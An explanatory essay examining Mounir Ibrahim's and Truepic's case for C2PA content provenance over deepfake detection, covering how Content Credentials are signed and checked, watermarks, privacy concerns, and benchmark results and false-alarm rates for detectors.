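# Mounir Ibrahim's case for content provenance over deepfake detection

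## Mounir Ibrahim, Truepic and how Content Credentials work

Deepfakes are photos, videos and sound recordings generated or altered with AI to pass for genuine. The people working against them disagree about whether most of the effort should go into signing media when it is created, so that a record of its origin accompanies it, or into examining files afterwards for signs of fakery.

Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a file, and detection is the later examination of the file. Mounir Ibrahim, a former US diplomat who runs public affairs at Truepic, argues for provenance. The company sells provenance technology and helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the main technical standard for provenance.

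### Ibrahim and Truepic

Ibrahim was a Foreign Service Officer, a career diplomat in the US State Department, from 2009 to 2017. His Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Mounir Ibrahim*, lists postings in Damascus, Washington, Istanbul, Bogotá and at the US Mission to the United Nations in New York, as well as work advising ambassadors and cabinet members on Syria. In his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, Ibrahim (2024) traced his concern with verifying images to the embassy in Damascus.

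Ibrahim has held several posts in strategy and public affairs at Truepic. He is now Chief Communications Officer and Head of Public Affairs, according to the November 2026 version of *Trust what you see*, the company's About page. Much of his job is talking to lawmakers. Truepic's *2023 in review* records that he testified on deepfakes to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability on 8 November 2023 and took part in a Senate forum on AI transparency three weeks later.

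Truepic is a San Diego company founded in 2016, according to Qualcomm (2024), a chipmaker that works with it. Its two main products are secure capture software, which signs a photo or video as the user takes it, and signing technology for companies that want to add provenance records to their own output. Truepic's chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, described the second product in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media*. He said customers get software backed by a certificate authority, a body that vouches for the identity behind a signing key, and Truepic issues a separate certificate for every file. McGregor put the price of each certificate at "fractions and fractions of a penny".

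Most of Truepic's paying customers are outside journalism. Ibrahim named insurers such as USAA, and the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion, which use Truepic to check that a business asking to buy credit reports really exists. The 2026 announcements in Truepic's *Newsroom* concern insurance, home loans and warranties. According to one, the phone-case maker OtterBox put images for more than 100,000 warranty claims through Truepic in four months. Provenance suits these uses because an insurer can ask a claimant to use a particular camera app, while nobody can ask that of a stranger who posts a video from a war.

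Truepic has long known about this gap and has filled part of it with detection. In 2018 it bought Izitru, an image-forensics startup, to handle photos that people had taken without Truepic's technology. McGregor told Axios at the time that getting Truepic's own method into phone cameras and social media would probably take ten years (*Truepic acquires rival startup to combat deepfakes*, 2018). Hany Farid, a computer scientist now at Berkeley, became an adviser to Truepic with that deal and still is one. The company's main product, Truepic Vision, now combines signed capture with Truepic's own tools for spotting manipulated images. Ibrahim's employer therefore works on both provenance and detection, although his public argument heavily favours provenance.

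The market for Truepic's certificates will grow if lawmakers and platforms do what Ibrahim recommends. Anyone may use the C2PA standard for free, and Truepic sells a supported version of it. In a blog post, Truepic compared this to Red Hat, which built its business on the free operating system Linux. McGregor told Hendrix that every piece of content generated on the internet should carry a signature and that Truepic wanted to "drive scale". This commercial interest does not make Ibrahim's recommendation wrong, and a company that had spent years on the problem would probably believe in its own solution anyway, but his word is weak evidence for how well Truepic's products perform.

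### The C2PA

The C2PA formed in 2021 to unify two earlier projects, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with Australian, British and Canadian partners. Adobe ran the Content Authenticity Initiative, and Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which dealt with disinformation in news. The coalition's founders were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, according to the press release of 22 February 2021 on C2PA's *News* page. The first full specification followed in January 2022.

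Truepic is still on C2PA's steering committee, the organisation's top membership tier. C2PA's *Membership* page listed eleven committee members in late November 2026, including Truepic, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok. Of the six founders, Arm and Intel have moved to lower tiers. Each steering member picks its own representative, and under the C2PA charter the committee approves the technical working groups and their plans. Truepic is by far the smallest technology company on the committee. Some of the other members have a financial stake in it, since its investors include Adobe, Sony and Microsoft's venture fund M12.

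Records that follow the standard are called Content Credentials, as is the label that shows them to viewers. Version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), is dated 5 January 2026. It extended the system to live video and plain text documents, among other things (C2PA, 2026).

### One photograph, from camera to viewer

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera app that follows the standard. The app gathers statements about the image, which the standard calls assertions, such as the time, the device, perhaps the place, and the fact that a camera produced it. C2PA (2025), in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*, counted twenty standard kinds of assertion. Every record must contain two of them, a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a "hard binding", which ties the record to this exact file.

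The hard binding depends on a hash, a short value computed from the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The app hashes the photograph, leaving out the part of the file where the record will go, and writes the result into the hard binding.

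Next the app creates a small structure called the claim, which refers to each assertion by its hash, and then signs the claim. The app makes this digital signature with a private key, which must stay secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't be used to make signatures. One signature protects the photograph and all the assertions, because the signed claim contains a hash of each assertion, and one assertion contains a hash of the photograph. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which the app normally embeds in the image file.

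So far the signature shows only that the holder of some key made it. To link the key to a name, a certificate authority issues a certificate, a short document stating that a given public key belongs to a given signer. The C2PA uses the X.509 certificate format, which web browsers also use to check that a bank's site is genuine. Certificates expire, so the app should also get a time-stamp from an independent service to confirm that the file and its manifest existed at that moment. A phone with no connection can sign first and add the time-stamp later, provided the certificate has not expired by then.

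The photographer now opens the picture in an editing program, crops it, brightens it and exports a copy. The original hash no longer matches the file, so a program that supports the standard writes a second manifest. The program checks the first manifest and records the result, enters the original photograph as an "ingredient" of the new one, and adds the crop and the brightening to the list of actions. It then computes a new hash and signs with its own key. The first manifest stays in the file. An ingredient can also be a clip inside a longer video or the prompt given to an image generator.

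When a viewer opens the exported picture in a checking tool, the tool starts from the newest manifest. It recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the recorded one, then tests the signature with the public key in the certificate. Next, it traces the certificate to the authority that issued it and checks whether that authority is on a trust list of authorities whose signatures the tool accepts. If every check passes, the viewer can see who signed, when, and which edits the signers declared.

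The C2PA keeps its own trust list, separate from those that browsers use. Any certificate authority can apply to join through a conformance program, which started in late 2025 and also assesses cameras, apps and checking tools. Earlier credentials often depend on an interim list. At a conference of the news-industry standards body IPTC, Quinn (2025) said the C2PA would freeze that list on 1 January 2026 and that existing certificates would remain valid for older files.

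### A changed pixel and a missing manifest

If someone changes one pixel of the exported picture in a program that doesn't follow the standard but leaves the manifest in place, the recomputed hash will differ from the recorded one and the check will fail. In the video player that Truepic demonstrated to Hendrix, the icon that opens the provenance details would disappear. The failed check shows that the file has changed since the last signature, but not whether someone forged a face or a website made a slightly smaller copy to save space, because either change alters the hash.

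A forger might try to fix this by writing the new hash into the manifest, but that breaks the signature because the signed claim no longer matches the assertions. The forger could instead sign a new manifest, but then the certificate either does not trace back to an authority on the trust list or identifies a signer who is accountable for the record. However, the C2PA allows a file with gaps in its history to receive a new credential, and trust then depends on the last signer. A valid credential with a short history does not show what happened to the picture before that history begins.

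Removing the manifest altogether is simpler. The photograph looks the same, but the checking tool finds no record to test, and the file may show no sign that it ever had one. The hash therefore exposes a forger only if the broken manifest is still in the file. If the forger deletes it, the result is an ordinary unsigned picture, like nearly every picture made before the standard. Manifests are also often removed without dishonest intent. The C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms routinely lose or corrupt manifests when resizing and recompressing uploads.

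The standard also lets the signer store a copy of the manifest in an online repository and link the picture to it in a way that survives the loss of the embedded record. The link can be a watermark, which is an identifier hidden in the picture that a matching decoder can read. It can also be a fingerprint, a value that a service computes from what the picture looks like and uses to search for a close match among stored values. Because the match doesn't have to be exact, the search can return the record of a different but similar image, and the C2PA recommends that a person check the result. The C2PA calls credentials with such a backup "durable". The backup is optional, and it helps only if the signer set it up beforehand and the viewer's tool knows where to search.

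If no record turns up, the viewer learns very little. The NSA and its partners warn against trusting media less just because it is unsigned, since people leave provenance out to protect their privacy or because their equipment cannot record it. They also say the public may come to suspect unsigned media anyway once signed media is common.

### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential from a signer on the trust list establishes who signed the record and that the file and the record still match. With a time-stamp, it also establishes that both existed by a certain date. Someone would have to steal a key or break the cryptography to put a trusted company's signature on a picture that the company's systems never signed.

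The signer, though, is usually the maker of the camera or software, not the person who used it, so a credential on a phone picture doesn't necessarily reveal who took it. Nor does the signature prove that the statements in the manifest are true. If the camera's clock was wrong, the manifest will contain the wrong capture time and the signature will still be valid. How far the other statements can be trusted depends on how well the product protects its signing key and collects its data. The conformance program tries to show this by having the certificate authority record a security level in the certificate.

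A valid credential doesn't establish that the scene is true or that the caption is honest. A photographer can stage a rescue in the flooded street and still get a valid credential for the picture. Someone else can post a real photograph of the flood with a caption that places it in another city or year, and the credential will still pass because the caption is outside the signed file. If the photographer chose to include the date and place, a viewer who checks the record may notice the contradiction.

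Neither the standard's supporters nor its critics dispute any of this. The C2PA writes that Content Credentials show whether provenance data is well-formed, untampered and from a trusted signer, but not whether it is "true". It presents them as a complement to fact-checking and deepfake detection. Ibrahim told the Senate that they "should not be considered stamps of blind trust".

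## Ibrahim's case for provenance

Ibrahim's argument began with the war in Syria and now extends to drone strikes and car insurance. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, recalled writing eight years earlier that image authentication could help hold Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, accountable for war crimes. Between 2020 and 2026 his articles and testimony rest on five premises:

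1. People, businesses and governments now base important decisions on digital images.
2. AI has made convincing fakes cheap, and they do the most harm to local communities and businesses, which have few means of debunking them.
3. The existence of fakes lets liars dismiss genuine evidence.
4. Signing media at creation is "proactive", while detection is "reactive".
5. Media moves constantly between platforms, so the record of its origin will survive only if all of them can read the same open standard.

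Ibrahim concludes that cameras, AI generators and platforms should adopt the C2PA standard.

### Decisions that depend on images

Ibrahim (2022) wrote in the Fortune article *Synthetic media and deepfakes are here–but our economy isn't ready* that ordering food, dating online and claiming on insurance usually begin with a picture or video. He illustrated the danger of fakes with pictures of a Jeep with a damaged bumper, which took about 70 seconds and a five-word prompt to make in DALL-E mini, a public image generator. A dishonest customer could send pictures like these to a company that gives refunds without question. Ibrahim also warned that courts might admit fakes as evidence, or might stop accepting photos and videos altogether because nobody could tell which were authentic.

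By 2026 Ibrahim was more concerned with decisions that AI systems make or heavily influence. He cites a survey by the insurance-data company Verisk in which 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents and only 32% felt very confident of detecting deepfakes. These figures don't show what share of claims is fake or how much the fakes cost. In April 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission also asked for information about fraud in product recalls, including the use of AI-generated images.

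### Who suffers from cheap fakes

In a 2023 interview with Hendrix, Ibrahim said that anyone could debunk a fake picture of Donald Trump in handcuffs within seconds, but that a fake of a local school principal making racist remarks was much harder to disprove. He expected the worst results in places with a history of sectarian or racial tension, such as parts of India and Pakistan. In his 2024 Senate testimony, he cited deepfakes in New York and Maryland that showed school leaders making racist remarks, and described 4chan users sharing tools to make deepfakes of judges, prosecutors and defendants from streamed parole hearings in Louisiana.

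This is plausible, since few people check pictures of a school principal the way reporters check pictures of presidents. However, none of Ibrahim's evidence compares the harm to local communities with the harm to anyone else. Some of it is also weak. He told the Senate that deepfake phishing had grown by 3,000% in a year, citing an article on the technology site HackerNoon, but that figure means little without the number of attacks it started from.

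Provenance helps least with sexual deepfakes of women and girls, Ibrahim's clearest example of local harm. Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS and testified alongside Ibrahim in 2023, said that whether such an image is real is often "beside the point", because the victim suffers either way (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, 2024). Ibrahim suggested a narrower use for provenance, in which AI models would mark everything they produce so that police could trace the images and have them taken down. He acknowledged that most of this material comes from open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, but he hoped that guardrails on more of those models would push offenders towards tools that are harder to use. Truepic has since become less hopeful about voluntary marking. Most AI platforms have not adopted labelling "and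 may never do so", according to Truepic's *From 'Mirror of Reflection' to AI slop*.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The term comes from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, whom Ibrahim (2023) cites in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. *Don't Bring an AI Detector to a Deepfake Fight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a defendant who could raise doubt about an authentic video in court just by pointing out that deepfakes exist.

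Ibrahim ranks the dismissal of real footage as fake among the biggest problems that deepfakes create, and he encountered it before generative AI. He told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that he had watched protesters in Damascus being beaten as they tried to film the violence on their phones. Later, as an adviser at the United Nations, he saw similar images reach the Security Council, where governments undermined them by simply calling them fake. Gregory, who sells no provenance product, supported him at the same hearing, saying that WITNESS frequently sees people dismiss real footage by claiming that AI generated it.

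Provenance has an advantage over detection when someone claims that authentic footage is fake. A detector that finds no sign of fakery may have missed something, whereas a valid signature gives the footage's defenders positive evidence of where and when it originated. The denier then has to explain how a trusted camera or app signed a fake. A government that is knowingly lying will probably deny the footage anyway, but undecided listeners could check the signature.

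All this depends on the witness having signed the footage. In Axios' *A digital breadcrumb trail for deepfakes* (2019), Gregory predicted that authentication would in practice exclude people in the Global South and people with "jailbroken" phones (phones with the maker's restrictions removed). He thought those left out would probably be women and people in rural areas. If signed footage becomes normal, an official who wants to discredit a video from one of them will also be able to cite the missing signature. Ibrahim proposes building signing into ordinary phones, which would leave fewer people without it but would not help with footage that already exists.

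### Documenting damage in Ukraine

Ibrahim's main example from the field is Project Providence, which Truepic and Microsoft set up in Ukraine. Teams there photograph war damage with a camera app that adds Content Credentials as they take each picture. A Ukrainian organisation, the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, used the app on a programme funded by the US aid agency USAID. Ibrahim told the Senate forum in November 2023 that the organisation had documented damage to more than 600 cultural heritage sites in about a year. He added that, according to the organisation, Ukrainian prosecutors had opened at least ten investigations using the images.

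Both figures come from people involved in the project. They suggest that the app works in a war zone and that prosecutors found the pictures useful. But an investigation is an early step, and the figures don't show whether a court accepted the images or whether the signatures influenced the prosecutors. Unsigned photographs of a ruined church might have been enough to open a case if they came from a known organisation.

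Like Truepic's insurance customers, the teams knew in advance that they would need signed pictures. The project is therefore good evidence that provenance can help organised investigators, but much weaker evidence that it can protect a bystander who happens to film an attack.

### How strongly Ibrahim rejects detection

Ibrahim (2020) made his firmest statement against detection in March 2020, writing in *To beat deepfakes, we need to prove what is real* that there was "no sustainable way to detect fake images in real time and at scale". Images lose almost all their metadata, such as the original date and place, as they travel online. Websites also compress and resize them, which destroys the fine detail detectors need to find altered pixels. Once a detection method is widely available, bad actors find a way round it. Because social media spreads a fake within seconds, even a correct debunking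 would probably come too late.

Ibrahim inferred that if detection won't work, the world "must prove what is real". This argument has two weaknesses. First, the loss of metadata is a problem for provenance too, because a website that discards an image's date and place can also discard its signed manifest. Second, proving that some images are real doesn't settle whether the unsigned ones are, and those include most of the images people argue about today. Someone still has to examine the unsigned images, and a detector may be one of the few tools available.

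Ibrahim's later statements are milder. At the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability hearing, he described provenance and detection as "a proactive measure versus a reactive measure" and said there was "no silver bullet". In his written testimony of 2024, he told senators that there was "no single solution" and left it to another witness to discuss what detection can do. That may have been courtesy towards an expert more than a change of mind, because he still doubts that AI will become good enough to identify visual deception. His reasons, given in 2026, were that bad actors can choose AI models that leave no identifying marks and that AI cannot reliably spot "cheapfakes", meaning media with simple edits or a false time, date or place.

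In none of these texts does Ibrahim call detection a losing arms race, although his 2020 point about workarounds comes close. Other people do use the phrase:

- Touradj Ebrahimi, who makes both deepfakes and detectors at the Swiss university EPFL, described the contest as an arms race that is "not winnable beyond the short term" in EPFL's *Deepfake Arms Race*. He has started working on provenance as well.
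- The Wharton School's Mack Institute wrote of a "technological arms race" when it introduced an interview with Sherif Hanna, a vice president at Truepic. Hanna argued that establishing which photos are true was a better strategy than getting better at spotting fakes. In The Index Project's *Restoring truth and trust online*, he spoke of a "vicious circle".

David Doermann, a computer scientist who managed research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made much the same point. He told the House hearing that whenever researchers release a detector, adversaries can use AI to hide the traces it relies on. Ebrahimi and Doermann are better witnesses on this than Hanna because they have worked on detection, while Hanna worked for a company selling the alternative.

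### One standard across platforms

A photo may pass through a phone, an editing program and several websites. Ibrahim told the Senate forum that provenance works only if each of them can read the existing record and add its own changes. He therefore considers interoperability one of the most critical requirements and prefers an open standard to any one company's system.

Truepic calls the resulting network of cameras, signing services and displays "authenticity infrastructure". McGregor told Hendrix in 2023 that the company was "really exclusively" building this for the internet. The idea is older than Truepic. Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group of software developers, began building trustworthy camera tools about fifteen years ago. By about 2013 they were pitching an "Eye Witness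 Mode" for ordinary cameras, and Gregory says they approached the big technology companies, including Apple, too early. They wanted to help people whose real footage was being denied, and Ibrahim's case starts from the same problem.

### The dispute over watermarks

Ibrahim rejects watermarks as a solution on their own because he insists on interoperability. He accepts that a watermark can work very well while one platform controls both the content and the decoder. Once the picture moves to another platform, though, that platform probably can't read the mark. The owner could publish the decoder, but bad actors could then use it to learn how to remove watermarks from fakes or add them to real pictures. A false "made by AI" mark on a real photograph would be very useful to someone who wanted to deny that it was genuine.

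Hany Farid, Truepic's adviser, sees watermarks as one part of a combination. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, published Farid's evidence to the Senate hearing at which Ibrahim also testified. Farid described a stool with three legs:

- **Metadata** is text attached to the file, and anyone can remove it fairly easily.
- **A watermark** is part of the picture, so it can survive when the metadata disappears, though a skilled attacker may get it out.
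- **A fingerprint**, which Farid called a signature, stays on the company's own server. If an attacker removes the other two, the company can use it to recognise the picture and reattach its credential.

Farid said that none of the three is enough alone, and that together they deal with a good part of the problem but are "not bulletproof".

The C2PA's "durable" credentials work along these lines, which answers much of Ibrahim's objection. The watermark only has to lead to the stored manifest, which has its own signature, so a forger who adds a false watermark can't produce a trusted manifest to go with it. The forger could copy a watermark from another picture, but a viewer who opened the manifest would see that it described something else. Watermarks can still be removed, and checking tools on different platforms still need access to the right decoder.

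Ibrahim still sees some use for watermarks. Three weeks before the Senate forum, he told the House that an invisible mark on AI images could help the police trace them. This is consistent with his objection, because the police could keep the decoder to themselves.

### Surveillance and optional signing

Recording when, where and with what device someone took a picture could endanger that person. Gregory warned the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that governments could misuse provenance "for surveillance and stifling freedom of speech". He wanted systems to record how people made a piece of media, not who made it, and to collect no personally identifying information by default. For example, viewers might need to know that a video was altered with AI, but not which political satirist altered it.

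Ibrahim told the Senate forum that Truepic does not want credentials on by default for camera images. It wants phones and apps to offer a secure mode that people can choose, as they do portrait mode, and to let them decide what information to include. Asked about this a year later, he told senators that "it is my choice" whether to add credentials to a photo on his own phone. For AI output, however, he supports automatic signing, which he compared to an assembly line. The distinction makes sense because a mark on an AI image can identify the generator without revealing anything about the user.

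Apple has shown that a camera can also protect its user's identity. Its Reference Image feature, announced in September 2026, signs the raw data in the camera sensor when the user chooses that mode. The finished pictures all carry the same Apple signature, and the system does not rely on location data. Gregory praises Apple for not linking trust in an image to the photographer's identity.

Optional signing may not stay optional, though. During the House hearing, Representative William Timmons asked whether AI could find and automatically delete videos that lacked the right metadata. Even as a question, this shows how quickly a voluntary record can become a requirement for being heard. Ibrahim's own 2026 proposal raises a similar problem, because he wants authenticated images to be a basic condition "for all decisions of consequence", and a person whose insurer or government accepts only signed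 photos has little choice about signing. That may be reasonable for a car insurance claim, where the insurer already knows the customer's name and address, but it would be much worse for an anonymous witness to a crime by the state.

### What Ibrahim asks of governments and platforms

Ibrahim has mostly asked governments to fund research, support education and set an example. In 2023 he urged US agencies to put Content Credentials on their own communications, so that the public would get used to seeing them and could recognise impostors. He also wanted the National Science Foundation and several government departments to fund research into the best ways to display and explain the labels. In 2024 he named education and research funding as the most immediate need, and suggested that the G7 and G20 agree on best practices. He thought rules like the European Union's AI Act might go too far for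 Americans.

In *Highlights from SCSP's AI+ Expo*, about a June 2025 panel with Ibrahim, Truepic repeated the request for governments to explore the tools that private companies already use. The UK government was testing one of these tools, Content Credentials, on some of its own content by October 2026, according to *Content Credentials* (Government Communications, 2026).

Ibrahim says that social media companies and browsers "must not strip" credentials, and that social media companies must show them to viewers. He told the 2024 Senate hearing that platforms could also adjust their algorithms so that people see transparent content "without suppressing anything else". That would be hard to achieve, because moving one post up a feed pushes another down.

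Ibrahim told senators in 2024 that insurers and credit bureaus adopt provenance because fraud costs them money, but that dating, home-rental and other consumer sites had faced no financial incentives or consequences that would make them do the same. He asked Congress for research grants and public education, but neither would give those sites such a reason to adopt it. McGregor had been blunter in 2023, when he told Hendrix that some companies would probably need "legislative pressure" to act. By 2026 Ibrahim was citing the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act as reasons companies were adding credentials to AI output.

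## The case for detection and for using both

Detection needs no cooperation from whoever made the fake. A scammer who clones a voice will not sign the recording. Users of open-source image generators can remove an invisible watermark by deleting the line of code that adds it, as Gregory (2023) told Congress in *Testimony of Sam Gregory, Executive Director, WITNESS*. A detector can also examine pictures older than the C2PA standard and files that have lost their manifests. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) overstate the case slightly in *VendorBench-100* when they call detectors "the only recourse" for unmarked content. A fact-checker can sometimes find the original of an altered picture with a reverse image search, but this won't work for a scene that AI invented.

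Hany Farid expects detectors to succeed with live calls before they succeed with files, according to Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. Someone faking a file can spend all day improving it, but an impostor on a video call has to produce the fake in real time. The detector can also take five seconds to collect hundreds of frames.

### How detectors work

Most detectors are machine-learning models. Developers train them on many real and fake examples until they learn statistical differences, most of which people can't see. For example, many image generators enlarge a small internal version of the picture, which leaves regular patterns in the fine detail. The detector gives each file a score and labels it "real" or "fake" depending on which side of a threshold the score falls.

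Different ways of making fakes leave different traces, so a detector trained on older generators may miss the output of a new one. Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, told the Columbia Journalism Review that detectors go out of date "if they haven't seen new data types" in training. Small AI edits to real photographs are also hard to detect, because most of the picture is authentic and pulls the score for the whole image towards "real".

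Training a detector only on authentic photographs is one way to avoid dependence on old generators. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that learns the regularities cameras leave in pictures and looks for departures from them. This approach should remain effective for longer, although future generators may imitate cameras more closely.

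Farid also checks whether a scene is physically possible by examining shadows, reflections and movement, as Kupferschmidt (2026) reports in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*. In a photo with one light source, for example, lines drawn from points on the shadows through the matching points on the objects should meet at a single point. These checks don't depend on which generator made the picture, and an expert can show the result to a jury. But they take skill and time, and better generators make fewer physical mistakes.

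### What Doermann and Farid told Congress

At a hearing in November 2023, a member of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability asked David Doermann whether AI could tell if a video was a deepfake. "Not reliably enough", he replied, estimating "85 percent maybe". Because forgers learn from every detector that researchers release, he no longer considered finding and removing fakes a solution. Gregory wrote in his testimony to the same hearing that even a combination of techniques was unlikely to exceed 85–90% accuracy.

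A year later, at the Senate hearing where Ibrahim also testified, Farid gave a higher figure, telling senators to expect 90–95% accuracy "on a good day" for material from phones and social media. Neither he nor Doermann named a test that produced his figure, so the two figures aren't evidence that detectors improved between the hearings.

Farid was nevertheless much more positive about signing. He said it was the only technology that worked at the scale of the internet, with its billions of uploads a day. Forensic analysts can usually identify a fake if they have enough time, but he put the half-life of a social media post at 30 to 60 seconds. He still wanted detection to "clean up the mess" that signing leaves behind.

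Farid advises Truepic and also has his own detection company, GetReal, which started in 2022 and sells a product that analyses Zoom, Teams and Webex calls. His view of signing therefore favoured Truepic, but he also had a business reason to speak well of detection.

Ibrahim's claim about scale is right in a narrow sense. A computer can check signatures billions of times a day, but only on files that have them.

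### How detectors perform on real cases

Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real item. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Many open-source detectors have an AUC close to 1, a perfect score, on the laboratory collections their developers used, but do far worse on material from the internet. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On average, the open-source detectors' AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the laboratory collections. One audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

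Commercial tools did better. The best were 78% accurate on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team labelled some recordings as fake only when at least two commercial detectors agreed. But people had submitted many of these items because they couldn't tell whether they were real, so the collection is harder to classify than typical uploads.

Some of the gap between free and paid tools came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training settings of one of the free image detectors from the same benchmark and raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%, almost level with the best commercial tool.

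Political fakes gave similar results. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos, nearly all from social media. The best commercial tool, Reality Defender, classified 93.5% of the images correctly. But most of the collection was fake, so a program that answered "fake" every time would have scored about 86% on images and 82% on videos. Only four of the nine commercial image tools beat the image score, and none of the three video tools beat the video score, with the best reaching 77%.

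The comparison is harsh, since a program that calls everything fake is useless. The collection also included simple edits, such as those made in Photoshop, which many AI detectors are not designed to find. Even so, these are the fakes that voters saw. Three detectors from a DARPA programme that had already ended did worst on the images, with accuracies between 9% and 23%, which suggests that detectors can quickly lose accuracy without updates.

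More recent tests show that detectors' performance varies widely between kinds of media. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Most tools caught simple AI images. The best audio tools recognised cloned voices even after heavy alteration, but results on video were mixed. Most tools failed to flag an altered photo of an arrested woman that the White House had posted.

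### Missed fakes and false alarms

A detector's threshold matters as much as its ability to tell real from fake. Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. The best commercial tool was 96% accurate but called three of the real photos fake. Three of the other four commercial tools flagged no real photos but caught only 25–35% of the fakes. Two of those three had an AUC of at least 0.9, which means they generally gave fakes higher scores than real photos. With a lower threshold, they would have caught more fakes but probably also have flagged some real photos.

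The sample of 21 real photos is too small to show that a tool is safe to use on real photos. A detector that wrongly flags 13% of them would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 21. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, gave five detectors 15 authentic news photos of the war between the US and Iran. The detectors wrongly called the photos AI-generated in ten of 75 verdicts (13%). ScamAI made six of the ten mistakes, so Hive and Sightengine, which had flagged no real photos in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, made at most four between them.

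False alarms of this kind can add to the liar's dividend. An official who wants to dismiss a real photograph can run it through several detectors and publish only the result that labels it fake.

Some new detectors work well on images from recent generators. *SSAFE* (2026) tested one on recent smartphone and stock photos and on the output of 28 generators. After training on only 10,000 images, the detector recognized 98.3% of the real photos as real and caught 94.2% of the images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The figure was lower, at 80.8%, for one group in the test, labelled "Frames". These are the developers' own results, on curated photos and generator output, which are easier to judge than copies that several websites have compressed.

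*REALIS* (2026) shows how much a detector's measured performance depends on the fakes used to test it. Detectors averaged an AUC of 0.86 on its ordinary test images but only about 0.75 on a harder "Expert" set. Both comparisons used the same real photos, so the drop is due to the fakes alone.

The best image tools therefore roughly match Farid's 90–95%, while video tools score well below that. A buyer can't assume that a tool will perform equally well on other images. Reality Defender scored 93.5% on the political images but 85% on the images that Deshmukh and colleagues chose.

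### False alarms at internet scale

Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads and 1% of them are synthetic, which makes one million fakes and 99 million real items. Suppose also that its detector is equally accurate on both.

| Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 950,000 | 4,950,000 | about 16% |
| 99.9% | 999,000 | 99,000 | about 91% |

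If 1% of uploads are fake, most flags from a detector with 95% accuracy are wrong, because it checks 99 real items for every fake. This result depends heavily on the assumed share of fakes. If 20% of uploads were fake, about 83% of the flags would be right at the same accuracy, although the detector would still flag four million real items.

Doermann was referring to this problem when he told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that the false alarms would be almost prohibitive even at 99.9%. Whether they are depends on what the platform does with flagged posts. Deleting 99,000 genuine posts automatically would be indefensible, but a platform might reasonably send them for a second check with the other flagged items. None of the tests above shows that a detector can reach 99.9% on circulating material. NewsGuard used 15 real photos, and proving that figure would take thousands.

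A newsroom that examines a few suspicious files is in a much better position. If half of them are fake, 95% of the files flagged by a detector with 95% accuracy will be fake. Reporters can also look for the original, contact the photographer and wait before publishing. A court has even more time, and Farid says he testifies about specific artefacts he has found in a file, never just about a computer's result.

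Banks have to decide faster, but they can call the customer back on a known number. According to Scientific American, a lawyer used the same check to expose an impostor who had cloned Farid's voice. The lawyer got a call from Farid's number about a sensitive case, became suspicious and called him back. Farid compares frequent false alarms on video calls to car alarms, which people soon learn to ignore.

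### Gregory's case for both methods

Sam Gregory asked Congress to support provenance and to fund research into detection. In his written testimony, he argued that investigators need detection when a file has no provenance information or when someone has tried to hide the signs of manipulation.

He acknowledged that public use of free online detectors had increased doubts about real footage, and that the results often needed an expert to interpret them. Journalists, human rights workers and election officials frequently had neither good tools nor the training to use them. He called this a "detection equity" gap and said that funding better algorithms would not be enough to close it.

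WITNESS's later work supports him on this point. *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that the group's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts, could not get reliable results in 36% of the cases it analysed. The reasons included poor media quality and detectors trained on data that did not resemble the case. More detection research might fix the second problem, but a badly compressed video may no longer contain the evidence a detector needs. A signature added at the moment of recording could have helped in such cases.

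Gregory has worked on both methods. WITNESS belongs to the C2PA, and he helped create a detection benchmark from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS. *MNW benchmark* (Alimardani, Anlen and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50,000 items that the team generated for it, along with real cases from journalists and human rights defenders. The team plans to update the benchmark as new generators appear, which should help keep detectors from going out of date.

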